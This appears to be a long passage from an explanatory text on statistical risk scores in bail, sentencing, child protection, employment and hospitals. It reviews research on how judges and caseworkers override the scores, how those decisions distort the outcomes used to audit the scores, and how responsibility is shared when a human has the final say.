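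Recommendations can also make decisions harsher, because a judge who releases a defendant after a tool recommends detention takes on more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Albright cites the case of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime. One of the critics' complaints was that the bail did not fit the person's risk assessment.

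Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Albright cites research by Hausman on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool, but they changed its predictions at the same time. In a 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac describe a Virginia tool for sex offences that could only authorise longer sentences, yet average sentences fell after its introduction. They suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency.

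Albright's results are good evidence that recommendations do more than convey risk, but they don't measure blame directly. Judges may have eased bail because they thought the legislature had the right to set policy. They may also have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason for rejecting it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Comparing judges close to an election with judges who had years left to serve might help separate these explanations.

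Under all three explanations, a county can change who goes to jail by rewriting the advice attached to a score, without touching the model.

### One law, different counties

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that after the Kentucky law took effect, judges in mostly white rural counties eased bail more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. This difference alone can create a racial disparity across a state, even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike.

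| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| In rural counties | 800 | 200 |
| In urban counties | 200 | 800 |
| Lenient bail before: 30% in every county | 300 | 300 |
| Lenient bail after: 50% rural, 35% urban | 470 | 380 |
| Statewide rate after | **47%** | **38%** |

More people of both races are released without paying, but a gap of nine percentage points appears between the races where there was none before. An auditor who examined each county separately would find nothing wrong.

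Differences within courts may also have contributed to the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an early draft of Albright's work, from 2019, which found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often and that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white ones. Albright (2023) still reported that the recommendations had widened the gap between black and white defendants with identical scores.

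The April 2025 version reports no such result. It uses race only as a control variable when estimating the effect of the recommendations. Albright does not retract the earlier finding, but the paper's argument no longer includes it, so it is safer to treat it as provisional. Stevenson's finding about counties does not depend on Albright's earlier finding.

### Whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

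Kentucky's law changed how many people got lenient bail, but that change does not show whether judges picked the right cases when they rejected the advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this question in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk score.

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 70% who have the lowest scores. Comparing results without matching release rates would be unfair, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more missed court dates and arrests, even with excellent judgement. On this test, a judge who overrides the tool only because of a preference for more or fewer releases will do as well as the algorithm, and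 one who has useful information that the algorithm lacks will do better.

The court cannot observe what detained people would have done if released, so part of the comparison has to be estimated. Angelova and colleagues estimate it using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others.

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For a judge who releases 700 people, that is about 17 more people who miss court or are arrested. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

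The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues allow for chance in these estimates, and another test suggests the skill is real. They trained a second model to imitate each judge's decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The best judges did better than the models that imitated them, so they must have used other facts well. The remaining judges did worse than their models, which suggests the extra information mainly added errors.

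The two groups of judges would be hard to tell apart in advance. They had similar demographics, politics and experience, and they overrode the tool about equally often for similar defendants. The main visible difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding on bail. The other judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, and also tended to overreact to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

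Angelova and colleagues can call these overrides mistakes more confidently than anyone could in Virginia, because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Leniency toward young defendants is not supposed to affect the decision. The results were also similar for each type of misconduct and when the researchers weighted the types by their social cost. But the comparison takes each judge's release rate as given, so it cannot show whether the city was right to detain as many people as it did.

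### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

Child protection staff have used their discretion with better results. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. These workers decide whether to "screen in" each report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending someone to investigate. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will go into foster care or be reported again. If the foster care part of the score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

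The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong information into some of the scores, often by recording zero for things that had happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones for 11,802 reports. No agency could ethically have introduced such errors as an experiment, because that would have meant deliberately misleading staff about children in danger.

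Workers avoided many of the worst errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The investigations tended to support their judgement. More than half of the families whose displayed score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

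Workers could have avoided these errors without noticing the fault, or even looking at the score, because the call and the county's records still contained the right information. But they evidently did pay some attention to the tool. Among cases that should have required a supervisor's approval to close, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

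Workers were less successful at correcting the tool when its score was too high. When it wrongly flagged a case as needing a supervisor's approval to close, workers still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all flagged cases. A follow-up also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) used stronger statistical methods and found a slight automation bias in these flagged cases. The approval requirement may have contributed, since it made agreeing with the tool easier than correcting it.

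De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers coped so well. They could look up the original records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same habits. The tool also did not explain its scores. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have convinced workers that they did not need to check the records.

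### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Another research team asked whether workers had made the tool's effects fairer. They first published results in 2022, then repeated the analysis after the county sent them corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report these figures for cases in which workers had a choice:

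| Children screened in for investigation | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, if it had decided | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

When workers used the tool, their decisions showed a much smaller disparity than the tool would have produced alone, but almost the same disparity as before it was introduced. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that introducing the tool had not significantly changed racial or socioeconomic disparities. They also found no sign that workers overrode the tool more readily for one group than another.

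The "tool alone" figures are calculated as if the county investigated every child rated high risk. That would be 58% of all the children, many more than its staff investigated, so the figures could overstate the gap the tool would produce between black and white children in practice. But a stricter cut-off would not remove the gap. At the level that requires a supervisor's approval to close a case, the tool flagged 32.5% of black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap is smaller in percentage points than the one at the high-risk cut-off, but larger as a ratio.

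The corrected data reversed another result. The original analysis found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, while the new analysis found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which is better. They also object to grading the workers on the tool's targets, because the workers were deciding whether a family needed a visit now, not predicting foster care or future reports.

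A smaller gap in investigations may not have benefited black families if workers narrowed it by leaving more black children in danger. The Allegheny studies can't rule this out, because they have no measure of harm from outside the child protection system.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in a county whose tool came from the same developers as Allegheny's. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Grimon and Mills then linked the cases to hospital records from across the state.

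Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, built from conditions that doctors associate with abuse and neglect, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The average change was small, but the gains came from the most severely harmed 1% of children, a group that includes more than half of those with maltreatment confirmed in hospital. The teams investigated no more families than before.

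Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions, but they did not investigate children with high scores more often. The benefit came from shifting investigations towards children who later turned out to be in danger, whatever their score. Meeting notes suggest that teams with the tool talked more about family structure and what had changed since the family's earlier contact with the agency. The score may have saved them from having to piece together a long history, leaving more time for the new allegation.

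Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were estimating how much a visit would help a family, which the tool did not predict. A family at high risk of foster care may gain little from another visit, perhaps because the agency already knows its problems. A visit to a family with a moderate score could prevent an injury if a dangerous adult has just moved in. Like the college with one tutoring place to give, the agency has to decide who would benefit most.

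The results on disparities are encouraging but less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income fell by about half, but the changes were not statistically significant. Without the tool, teams investigated black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors. With it, they investigated low-scoring black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills detected no accompanying increase in harm. However, black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the researchers could have missed a real increase.

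The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed. They conclude that using the algorithm alone would probably have protected children less well than having workers use it, and would have led to disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income families. The evidence that access to the score helped is stronger than the evidence that workers with the score did better than the algorithm alone, because only the first rests on random assignment.

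### Why discretion helped in some places and not others

These studies seem to differ more than they do because they do not all use the same benchmark. Angelova and colleagues compare judges with an algorithm, while Grimon and Mills's main result compares people who have a score with people who don't. In the same workplace, a score could improve everyone's decisions and most people could still do worse than the score alone. The Allegheny workers appear to do much better than the tool, but not much better than they did in the past.

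Some differences between the two settings are probably real, including the quality of the information people have beyond the score. A hotline worker knows what the caller said that day, which may be the best evidence of whether a child is in danger and is mostly absent from the records behind the score. A bail judge may have little beyond the criminal history the algorithm already uses and details such as an out-of-state address, which the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study took too seriously. The best judges' decisions show that bail cases also contain useful information, but most of the other judges did not use it well.

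Working conditions may also matter. The child protection teams in the trial discussed each case together and wrote down their reasons, and the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams. Kentucky judges, by contrast, decide alone, by telephone, within minutes. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet studied whether a panel of bail judges would use a score better than one judge.

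A third difference is that staffing limits how many families a child protection agency can investigate. A worker who fears blame cannot investigate everyone, and the score can affect only which families get a visit. Judges have no such limit on how many people they require to pay bail, as Albright points out, so a judge who fears headlines can demand money from almost everybody. A recommendation can therefore do more to change the overall rate of money bail, as it did in Kentucky, and fear can more easily distort individual decisions.

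Some departures from a score look harmful only because the study measures one goal. Virginia's judges gave up some predictive accuracy to be lenient with young people, and child protection workers ignored high scores where a visit would do little good. Hospital records could show that the workers chose well, but reoffending records could not show whether the judges were right, because their leniency rests on a view about how much blame a young person deserves. An agency that wants to restrict overrides therefore has to find out why its staff make them. Banning overrides would stop Virginia judges from sentencing black defendants more harshly than their scores indicate, but it would also stop them from being lenient with teenagers.

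Restricting only the least skilled staff would avoid some of this loss, but a court would first need years of outcomes to identify them. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to focus on what the best judges consider, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. They have not tested such training, and it may be easier to teach judges which facts matter than how much weight to give them.

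## How decisions change the outcomes used to judge the score

A defendant's score is harder to check than a rain forecast because a judge acts before anyone learns the outcome. If the judge detains the defendant, no one sees what the defendant would have done if released. Help or supervision may also change what the defendant does. An audit that ignores the judge's decision can therefore find a disparity in a fair score or miss one in an unfair score.

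### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court's records show the outcome only for people who were released. Researchers call such records "selective labels" because the decision determines whose outcomes are recorded.

Suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who would cause no trouble if released, and a tool wrongly labels 40 of them high risk in each group. The judge detains 20 of the 40 in group A and releases everyone else in both groups. An auditor can't observe how the 20 detainees would have behaved if released, so the audit counts only the people who went free. The false positive rate then appears to be 20 out of 80, or 25%, in group A and 40 out of 100, or 40%, in group B. The tool therefore appears biased against group B, even though it made the same number of mistakes in both groups and the judge was harsher to group A.

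In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimated the missing outcomes for New York City using 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. The courts had assigned these cases almost at random to 268 bail judges, so each judge saw a comparable mix of defendants. If one judge had released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would have shown the rate for the whole city. No judge did, so the researchers plotted misconduct rates against release rates across judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

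They then tested an algorithm they had built, which used criminal history and current charges but not race. When it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the share that judges released, it recommended release for white defendants at a rate about 8 percentage points higher than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This disparity is in the algorithm's recommendations, which no judge saw.

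The figure is a weighted average of two gaps, one among people who would commit misconduct if released and one among people who would not. The published estimates imply roughly these rates:

| If released, the defendant would | Release recommended, white | Release recommended, black | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit no misconduct | 85% | 83% | 61% |
| Commit misconduct | 65% | 49% | 39% |

Most of the disparity therefore comes from the second row, where the algorithm wrongly recommended release more often for white defendants. Only that gap was statistically significant. An auditor who checked only how the algorithm treated harmless defendants could have missed the problem.

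Selective labels had little effect on this result. When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants, the disparity was 1.2 points smaller. The missing outcomes had a larger effect on accuracy. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), correcting for them reduced a simpler model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed its racial disparity.

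The reliability of these estimates depends on the extended trend. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, worked out what the New York data show without extending the trend. Suppose a judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants, and 30 of those released commit misconduct. If all 100 were released, the misconduct rate would be between 30%, if none of the other 15 committed misconduct, and 45%, if all of them did. Because the judges had comparable defendants, the true rate must lie within every judge's range.

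This leaves a range of 32.3% to 43.5% for black defendants and 28.1% to 39.2% for white defendants. The ranges overlap, so alone they don't establish which group has the higher rate. The earlier estimate of 43.6% for black defendants is roughly at the top of its range. Leaving sampling error aside, it could be right only if at least one judge had detained almost nobody who would have behaved.

Even without the trend, Kolesár and colleagues estimate a racial disparity of 4.0 to 8.2 points in the judges' own decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 9.6. They did not repeat the analysis for the algorithm.

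### Help that makes a correct score look wrong

In other settings, everyone's outcome is visible, but only after staff have tried to change it. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes German job centres, where a prediction of long unemployment can lead to a training place and a quicker return to work.

Suppose two groups of 100 jobseekers all have a 40% risk of long-term unemployment, and training halves that risk. The agency trains 80% of group A but only 20% of group B.

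| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80 | 20 |
| Long-term unemployed despite training (20%) | 16 | 4 |
| Long-term unemployed without training (40%) | 8 | 32 |
| Observed rate | **24%** | **36%** |

A score of 0.40 for everyone was a correct forecast of what would happen without training. An auditor would still call it miscalibrated, and more so for group A. If the developer changed the scores to match the outcomes, 0.24 for group A and 0.36 for group B, the agency would think group B was at greater risk, although the groups differed only in who got training.

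Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose judging such scores against the outcome that would occur without the intervention, written *Y*⁰. A score is then calibrated if, for every score *s* and group *a*:

$$P(Y^0=1\mid S=s,A=a)=s$$

They show that a score can satisfy both an ordinary fairness measure and its *Y*⁰ version only under strong conditions. In their tests, adjusting a model to equalise the ordinary measure sometimes made the *Y*⁰ version more unequal.

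In the example, the agency can use the people it did not train to correctly estimate each group's risk of long-term unemployment without training. Eight of the 20 untrained people in group A and 32 of the 80 in group B became long-term unemployed, which is 40% in both groups. This works only because selection for training was unrelated to risk. If caseworkers had selected the people at highest risk, those left untrained would have been at lower risk than average, and the estimate would be too low.

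Coston and colleagues address this with doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of who gets help with a model of what happens to people. It can give a sound estimate if either model is right. However, it also assumes that the records contain every fact that influenced both the decision to help and the outcome, and nobody can verify that from the records. The researchers consider this assumption plausible for a child abuse hotline, but it is doubtful where a worker acts on something the caller said that was never recorded.

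A hospital that ignores the effects of treatment when it evaluates a model may abandon the model because it helped patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such a model a victim of its own success. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If doctors prevent 40 of those cases, the hospital sees only 20 deteriorations among the 100 alerts, and the model's precision seems to be 20% instead of 60%.

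Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem. When treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the model's measured precision was off by about 65% of its true value, although the model itself had not changed. Their correction is:

$$\text{true precision}=\text{observed precision}-\frac{\text{tool's effect on the outcome rate}}{\text{share of patients with alerts}}$$

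In the hospital example, the tool reduced deteriorations by 4 percentage points and 10% of patients had alerts, so it prevented deterioration in 40% of patients with alerts. Adding these to the 20% who still deteriorated gives a corrected precision of 60%. This correction requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, and the tool must affect care only through its alerts.

If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, some may die because of the prediction, and the records will make the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies the conditions under which a model harms patients while continuing to predict well. It also shows that a fall in a model's ability to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones can be a sign that using the model has helped patients.

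### Models that change their own data

Developers often retrain a model on newer records when its accuracy falls. But if people acted on the old model's scores, those records already reflect its influence, which is an example of the ripple effect trap. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

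Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of people's records and outcomes once that model is in use. If ℓ measures the error on one case *Z*, the model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to create:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is at a stable point if retraining on those data would return the same model:

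$$\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A bank might charge more to borrowers with higher predicted risk. Suppose 10% would default at its lowest interest rate, which it charges when predicted risk is zero, and each extra point of predicted risk raises the default rate by half a point. If the model first predicts a 10% risk, 15% default. The bank retrains the model to predict 15%, and 17.5% default. The changes shrink with each retraining, and both the predicted and actual default rates approach 20%, the stable point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the error measure is suitably curved and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data.

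A stable score is calibrated to the outcomes that follow from its use, but it may not be the best score available. With squared error, the bank's performative risk is 0.16 at the stable point, but it would be only 0.10 if the bank gave everyone a score of zero. That score would be wrong about one borrower in ten, but the lower interest rate would make defaults rarer and easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

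A stable score can also hide a disparity that the bank created. Suppose a second group has the same 10% default rate at the lowest interest rate but smaller savings, so each point of predicted risk adds three-quarters of a point to its default rate. Its stable score is 0.40, twice the first group's. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but the whole gap comes from how the bank prices its loans.

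Sometimes retraining never produces stable scores. Suppose the employment agency retrains its model every year and gives 80 of its 100 training places to whichever group has the higher score. After the first year, the scores are 0.24 for group A and 0.36 for group B, so most places go to group B. The next year's outcomes are 36% for group A and 24% for group B, so most places go back to group A. The agency would keep finding that the groups' risks had reversed, although neither group had changed.

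Splitting the places evenly would produce a stable score of 0.30 for everyone. That score would predict outcomes correctly while the programme continued. But if the agency used it to decide whether to close the programme, the agency would underestimate the resulting unemployment by ten percentage points.

### A measured effect in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts whether each middle-school student will finish high school on time, and labels the student's risk low, moderate or high. A high-risk label is meant to bring the student extra help so that they graduate on time, which would make the prediction wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the labels had this effect.

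Among students close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval is −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect.

The scores were also too pessimistic, especially for white students. White students with scores near 0.35 and non-white students with scores near 0.60 graduated on time at about the same rate, 80%. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues warn that schools ranking students by score would help white students before non-white students at equal risk.

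Effective help could also produce this pattern by making students graduate more often than the model predicted. An effect of about five points is much too small to explain a 45-point error, although students far below the cut-off may have benefited more than those near it. Better records could help settle the question, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response to the scores.

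The Wisconsin result is uncertain partly because only 1,888 students were close enough to the cut-off for the main comparison. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many people researchers would need if they could assign predictions at random. If *a* and *b* are the outcome rates under two different predictions, the minimum number in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

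$$N=3.841\times\frac{2(a+b)-(a+b)^2}{2(a-b)^2}$$

A trial would need about 610 students in each group to detect a rise in graduation from 70% to 75%, and about 16,000 in each to detect a rise to 71%. Even with those numbers, it would detect the effect only about half the time, because the formula sets the sample size so that the expected difference is only just statistically significant. Giving schools random predictions would also mean telling them that some struggling students were safe. A trial that only withheld real scores would avoid this.

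### What the corrections assume

Each method replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption, so the right choice depends on how the institution makes its decisions.

| Method | Main assumptions | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend across judges | Cases reach judges at random; judges affect misconduct only through release; the trend continues to 100% | The people whom even lenient judges detain are unusually dangerous, or unusually safe |
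| Calculate limits from each judge | The first two assumptions above | The range is too wide to guide a decision |
| Adjust for recorded facts | The records include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome; similar people receive different decisions | Staff act on unrecorded information |
| Compare people near a cut-off | People just above and just below it are alike | The effect is different far from the cut-off |
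| Withhold scores at random | The groups are large enough, and staff do not learn the withheld scores | Withholding a useful score puts people at risk |

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers when judges act on unrecorded information. It obtains exact answers by assuming that, among people with the same records, whether someone is released is unrelated to their potential for misconduct.

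Experts could instead estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies this approach for neurological patients. But doctors' expectations of recovery also influence who gets treatment. If those expectations are too pessimistic for one group, asking similar doctors for the estimates may reintroduce the same error into the data.

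Some quantities cannot be estimated precisely even with hundreds of thousands of cases. Kolesár and colleagues considered a rule requiring the strictest 90% of New York judges to release as many people as the most lenient 10%. If the judges chose people whom no judge currently releases, there would be no evidence about how those people behave. Based on random assignment alone, the misconduct rate among the newly released could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. For black defendants, the range narrows to between 44.9% and 58.0% if judges rarely disagree about whom to release. The researchers based this assumption on appeal judges in São Paulo.

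A perfect randomised trial would leave another gap, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. Suppose tutoring raises a group's graduation rate from 70% to 75%. It may have helped five students in every hundred and harmed none, or helped 30 and harmed 25. Both would produce the same graduation rates, so a school could rule out the second possibility only by assuming that tutoring rarely does harm or by finding other evidence of its effects.

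## Who is responsible when a person has the last word

People who think an official has treated them badly often can't prove it, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. They can still demand that someone explain the decision, listen to an objection and answer for the result. Many laws try to secure this by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person sees the model's output and has formal authority over the final decision.

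### Why people want a human decision-maker

Suppose a defendant missed two court dates last year because she was in hospital. A risk score that counts missed dates will count both. If she explains this to a judge, the judge can conclude that the absences are not evidence that she is unreliable. The score can't reflect her explanation unless its developers included the reason for each absence in the data.

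A hearing can matter even when it doesn't change the outcome, because it lets a defendant take part in the decision instead of merely being processed. But she takes part only if she can put her case to someone able to accept it.

Discretion also helps with cases that nobody foresaw. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a paradox identified by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Judges, police officers and social workers must treat everyone alike by following rules, but they must also respond to individual circumstances, and each aim limits the other. Public policies often have vague or conflicting goals, so someone has to work out what a policy requires in a particular case.

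The same discretion lets an official act on prejudice, and it is more likely to benefit a defendant with a good lawyer. A written rule against counting absences for hospital treatment would help every patient, including those too frightened to speak. A court can also hear people without giving the judge unlimited power to depart from a score. For example, a clerk could correct the record and recalculate the score.

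The moral case for a human decision-maker therefore depends on what that person can do in practice. A judge with only a few minutes on the telephone, as in Kentucky, may have full authority to respond to reasons but little chance to hear them.

### What oversight rules ask of people

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they took three approaches.

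| What the documents emphasise | Number | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve each output |
| Preserving human discretion | 14 | People often override the wrong recommendations |
| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | None defines the term precisely, and the usual remedies don't reliably help |

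Twelve of the texts in the first row explicitly give people the right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people whom the decision may already have harmed, and who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

Green also surveyed evidence beyond the experiments on people who monitor algorithms. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In other studies, automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors.

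Part of the difficulty is the task itself, since judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this one of the "ironies of automation".

But a person doesn't have to predict better than a model overall to correct some of its errors. The hotline workers in Allegheny County avoided many of the tool's worst mistakes, probably because they had the call and the original records. Green acknowledges that study but gives it little weight against the other evidence. The later trial with hospital records also found that social workers protected children better when they had a score. Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, though it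 is a good reason to make an agency show that its own staff can.

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Allegheny County similarly cited workers' willingness to use their discretion as a reason to expect few unintended harms from its tool.

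These examples show that agencies use human oversight to defend their tools, but Green doesn't measure how often an agency would have abandoned a tool without that defence. The argument is most convincing when the objection to a tool isn't about errors. If it is unjust to jail people for what they might do, a judge who corrects every mistaken score is still helping to run an unjust system.

### *State v. Loomis*

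Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a police officer. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and gave him six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

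Loomis argued that the judge had violated his right to due process. He couldn't examine how COMPAS weighed the facts because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described groups of similar offenders instead of him, and that it took gender into account.

The court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required every report that contains a COMPAS score to include a written warning to judges that the method is secret, that the scores rely on group data, and that in some studies, researchers have questioned whether the tool treats minority offenders fairly.

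The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green finds a contradiction in relying on this statement. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one if it may inform only the sentences a judge would have imposed anyway.

The court allowed COMPAS to influence other choices, such as the conditions of supervision, which removes part of the contradiction. But it also approved using scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and a judge who does that is using the score to help decide whether to imprison them.

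The safeguard also depends on judges knowing how a score has affected them. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments apparently gave risk more weight after seeing a score, without noticing the change. A judge may sincerely but wrongly say that the sentence would have been the same without the score. A written warning to be careful doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't indicate which scores to distrust or by how much.

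### Making the agency justify the tool

Green would instead move the main check from the official who handles a case to the institution that adopts the tool. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the agency could automate most of it. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless good evidence shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

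An agency that plans to combine the two would then test the combination, first with lay people and then with its own staff, and plan how to monitor overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would review the report. Green models this review on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

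The proposal would make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame a caseworker for a tool they had chosen and defended in public. But a small county may not be able to afford two rounds of experiments, and making unaided human judgement the default could preserve a biased process while the agency gathers evidence. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm is still free to improve its existing process, but the proposal doesn't require it to do so.

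Public approval can't replace an individual appeal. A council's decision to let a benefits agency use a fraud score can't settle whether the agency has misread one family's bank statements.

### Who takes the blame

After an accident, people often blame the operator closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, at the expense of a person who had only limited control over it.

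One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that workers were trying to unclog when the accident began.

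The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, but not yet on that plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice at taking over when the automation disconnected.

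When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

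Elish doesn't claim that operators in these cases did nothing wrong, or that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In one exception, the press blamed the computer after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months examining them and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, though she expects public blame to influence liability.

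Holding the person with the last word responsible makes more sense for some users of risk scores than for others. The Detroit police arrested a black man after a false facial recognition match, and their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the officers. According to Green, the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to deploy such an unreliable system.

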